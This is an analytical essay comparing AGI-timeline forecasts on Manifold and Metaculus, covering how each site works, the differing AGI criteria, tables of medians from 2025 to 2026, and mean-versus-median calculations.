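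p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 50% and d at 20%, the price is 44%, a modest discount. The discount can explain a fall in prices only if traders' fear of catastrophe grows. For it alone to explain the drop in "before 2028" from 47% to 15%, traders would have had to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from zero in February 2025 to 80% by October, and nothing suggests that they did.

In spring 2025, Manifold's price for AGI by the end of 2029 was 61%. A trader pointed out in the comments that Kalshi, where people bet real money, had a 65% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the same date. The questions differ, since a company can announce AGI without having built it, but the similar prices make it less likely that the use of play money was badly distorting Manifold's price at the time.

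Finally, a creator can move a price by changing the question. An early version of Reeves's FAQ for Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* made passing a long adversarial Turing test "a necessary but not sufficient condition". After traders objected, he dropped the requirement while the market was open, which made it easier for an AI to count as AGI. Anyone who noticed the edit should have paid more for the early years, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

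## How do they compare with the AGI questions on Metaculus?

In February 2025, Manifold's traders expected AGI about two years earlier than Metaculus's forecasters did. By late October the two groups gave almost the same chance of AGI before 2029, even though Metaculus's main AGI question requires a robot that can build a model car and RemNi's yearly series on Manifold doesn't. The sites also display different statistics, so their headline years can be several years apart even when the two groups agree.

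### How Metaculus works

Metaculus users submit forecasts rather than trade. For a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution, and the site combines these into a community prediction, giving recent forecasts more weight. It displays the median and the quartiles, the dates by which the combined probability reaches 25% and 75%. On 22 February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. It also had 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199, enough to raise the mean by about three years.

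Metaculus users earn points for accuracy instead of a payout. The baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the peer score compares it with other people's forecasts. On one question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the community gave a 63% chance to something that didn't happen. That forecast's baseline score was −56.8, which is worse than chance, but its peer score was 46.5, so most individual forecasters did worse.

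Metaculus avoids some of the problems that distort Manifold's prices for distant dates, because forecasters who change their minds only have to enter a new distribution. They don't have to outbid anyone or tie up mana until the 2040s. But they lose very little by being wrong, and the main AGI question doesn't close until December 2199. Someone who knows much more than the crowd also has less influence as one of about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus than on Manifold, where they could move the price as far as their mana allowed.

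### The three questions

The easiest is about "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires one system to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots.
- Solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
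- Match the 75th percentile of students on the math sections of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The main AGI question has harder requirements. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text. Given a suitable robot body, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt. It must be a single system rather than a set of specialized programs joined together, so it should be able to, for instance, explain its reasoning on a test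 question or name the parts of the car as it builds.

The question can also resolve without a demonstration, either on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. These rules rely more on trust than Reeves's approach does, but Brockman's and Huang's September 2026 claims wouldn't qualify, because neither man specified a test.

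Matthew Barnett's question, which the house market cites, is only about the Turing test. The test lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human participants must all be experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, half the judges need to rate it more human than only one of them. This criterion is more exact than the Long Bets rule, and perhaps more lenient than "indistinguishable from a human" sounds.

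### Which requirements are out of date?

The Loebner Prize is no longer much use as a standard. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 and resolved as ambiguous. The question on weakly general AI accepts an equivalent test, so it can still resolve, but someone has to decide whether a given test is equivalent.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted every requirement except the Atari game as already met, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

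Mollick's three results come from three different models, but the question requires one system to do everything. The GPT-4.5 result also presumably rests on Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats. Even the SAT result is less certain than it looks, because a model trained on much of the web has probably read more than ten SAT exams. Newer models could very likely repeat all three results, but Mollick's list doesn't bring the question as close to resolving as "three out of four" suggests.

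The video game Montezuma's Revenge has been a good reason to bet against weakly general AI. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader put Ṁ500 on NO because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Metaculus still listed its question on weakly general AI as open in about July 2026. The game may not remain an obstacle for long, given how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

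The two benchmarks in the main AGI question are also out of date. In February 2025, the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand could cite only a 22% score for GPT-4 on APPS, and noted that most of the best models had no published results on either benchmark. In September 2026, AGI Society listed a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Such a model should pass the interview-level programming requirement, unless APPS contains so many errors that no model can reach 90%. The main remaining obstacles are the Turing test and the model car task.

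Metaculus has also relaxed the MMLU requirement, which used to include a minimum of 75% in every subject. Copies of the question from February and March 2026, on Longterm Wiki's pages *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, include only the 90% average.

Some people doubt that the main Metaculus question is strict enough to identify AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves YES if the market's creator isn't comfortable calling the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI. It stood at 76%, but with only seven traders and a volume of Ṁ77, it reflects just a few people's opinions.

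### The medians

The table gives each median, with its quartiles in brackets where they are available.

| Date | Weakly general AI | Main AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | – |
| February 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| August 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
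| 26 February 2026 | – | Apr 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | Sep 2032 |
| About July 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |
| November or early December 2026 | – | Apr 2030 |

Throughout 2025, the Metaculus median for the arrival of weakly general AI stayed about two years away. It was 23 months away in January, 22 in July and 24 at the end of October. The gap shrank only in 2026, to about 14 months by July.

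The median on Metaculus's main AGI question moved more than three years later during 2025, then moved back. The latest reading, taken after 10 November 2026, is 15 April 2030, which is within two weeks of the February 2025 median.

Manifold's dates also moved later in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 they had hardly begun to move earlier again. Metaculus's median moved earlier by only nine months between October and mid-March, and most of its shift back came after that. Manifold's last available prices are from April and May, so we can't tell from them whether its traders were slower to respond to the year's advances or followed soon after.

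### How much of the difference is the definition?

When Ånestrand compared the two sites in February 2025, Manifold gave about even odds of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus's median was around the middle of 2030. He thought the definitions might explain the difference, because an AI could do all purely intellectual work before any robot could build the model car that Metaculus requires. But he also noted that a system might meet all of Metaculus's criteria and still be unable to replace remote workers. He considered RemNi's wording more subjective but closer to what AGI means.

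Both of the dates he compared were medians, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap.

On Metaculus, the forecast date seems to depend a lot on how AGI is defined. In late October 2025, the median was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the main question, almost six years later. Metaculus's median for Barnett's Turing test was in between, at May 2029. The main question includes a similar Turing test, so forecasters seem to have thought that meeting its car and benchmark requirements would take about four more years. Part of that gap could be because different people answered, since Barnett's question had only 175 forecasters and the main one had about 1,800.

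Manifold's yearly series did not consistently show a higher chance of early AGI than Metaculus, as it should have if the robotics requirement adds years to Metaculus's date. The next table compares the two on the chance of AGI before 2029. The Metaculus figures are estimates that assume the probability is spread evenly between the first quartile and the median.

| Date | Manifold's yearly series | Metaculus's main question |
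|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | about 41% |
| Late October 2025 | 26% | about 26% |
| Spring or summer 2026 | 29% (April) | about 32% (July) |

The 16-point gap disappeared in eight months, while the robotics requirement stayed the same. So either robotics was never the main reason for the gap, or something else changed enough to offset its effect. Manifold's traders may have lost more enthusiasm than Metaculus's forecasters, or they may have expected a stricter judge once RemNi left. These prices can't distinguish between the two explanations.

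It is also unclear how closely forecasters read the criteria. Someone who answers the title of the main question, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", may not consider the Ferrari requirement. If many forecasters do this, the differences between the two sites' definitions affect the forecasts less than their wording suggests.

### The same question on both sites

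Tetraspace's copy of the main Metaculus question should avoid the problem of differing definitions, because it is supposed to resolve by the same criteria. However, its text still includes the old 75% minimum for every MMLU subject. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* had an expected year of 2036.38, or about May 2036. Metaculus's median in mid-March was 3.7 years earlier, in September 2032.

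Most or all of that gap could come from comparing a mean with a median. The quartiles from October 2025, when the median was nine months later than in March, are enough for a rough estimate of Metaculus's mean. They divide the probability into four equal parts. Taking the middle of each of the first three gives about 2027.3, 2031.1 and 2039.5. The last part covers everything after June 2045, so its average is a guess. If it is 2060, the mean is:

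(2027.3 + 2031.1 + 2039.5 + 2060) / 4 ≈ 2039.5

This is six years after the October median. The mean would be 3.5 years after the median if the last part averages 2050, and 8.5 years after if it averages 2070. So a difference of 3.7 years is near the low end of what we would expect if both crowds had the same beliefs. On the middle estimate, Tetraspace's traders expected AGI a little earlier than Metaculus's forecasters.

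There is a complication in how Manifold calculates the year. Its older numeric markets have a single price, p, instead of a price for each year. According to Manifold's developer documentation, the site converts p to a number in one of two ways:

Linear scale: year = min + (max − min) × p

Logarithmic scale: year = (max − min + 1)^p + min − 1

If Tetraspace's market is one of these, traders have only moved a single number up or down, without giving a distribution. On a linear scale, that number is the mean. On a logarithmic scale, distant years count for less, so the displayed year falls between the median and the mean. With a range from 2021 to 2100, the logarithmic formula gives about 2036 for the same four parts, almost exactly what the market showed. On either scale, the two crowds could agree about when AGI will arrive.

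But 23 traders are too few to show that the crowds agreed. A year earlier, the same market had displayed an expected year of 2036.04, with the same number of traders and the same rounded volume of Ṁ12,000. The expected year moved by only four months, while Metaculus's median shifted later by almost two and a half years between February 2025 and March 2026. Traders seem to have set the price once and then mostly left it alone, so its match with Metaculus in spring 2026 may be partly luck.

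### The hard Turing test on both sites

The house market has far more traders than Tetraspace's copy. When it opened, its description cited a Metaculus median of July 2028 and about an 88% chance that an AI would pass the Long Bets test before 2030.

By autumn 2025, forecasts for the two outside tests that the market cites were quite different. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, and forecasters put the chance at 85%. Barnett's other question had a median of May 2029 and an upper quartile of October 2033, which implies about a 54% chance before 2030. A trader's estimate could therefore change by about 30 percentage points depending on which test they had in mind. In April 2025 the market itself gave a 62% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, between the two.

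The house market's headline was also later than the forecasts for Barnett's test can explain. This time it is possible to put a limit on the mean. The quartiles are November 2026, May 2029 and October 2033, and the house market counts nothing later than 2049. Suppose each quarter of the probability falls in the latest year it can:

(2026 + 2029 + 2033 + 2049) / 4 ≈ 2034

Even this extreme case is earlier than the dates the house market showed in March 2026, which were 2036 and 2038. Metaculus's forecasters might have revised their Turing test forecast over the winter, but their median for the main question moved to an earlier date during those months, so it seems unlikely that they pushed the Turing test alone back by much.

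The written definitions don't obviously explain the difference either. The house market requires only an AI that *could* pass, whereas Barnett's question requires a credible report that one has passed, so Metaculus's date should be later. Traders may have had a stricter test in mind than Barnett's, which has a fairly generous pass mark. Otherwise, either Manifold's traders were more skeptical or a few large bets on the 2040s moved the average.
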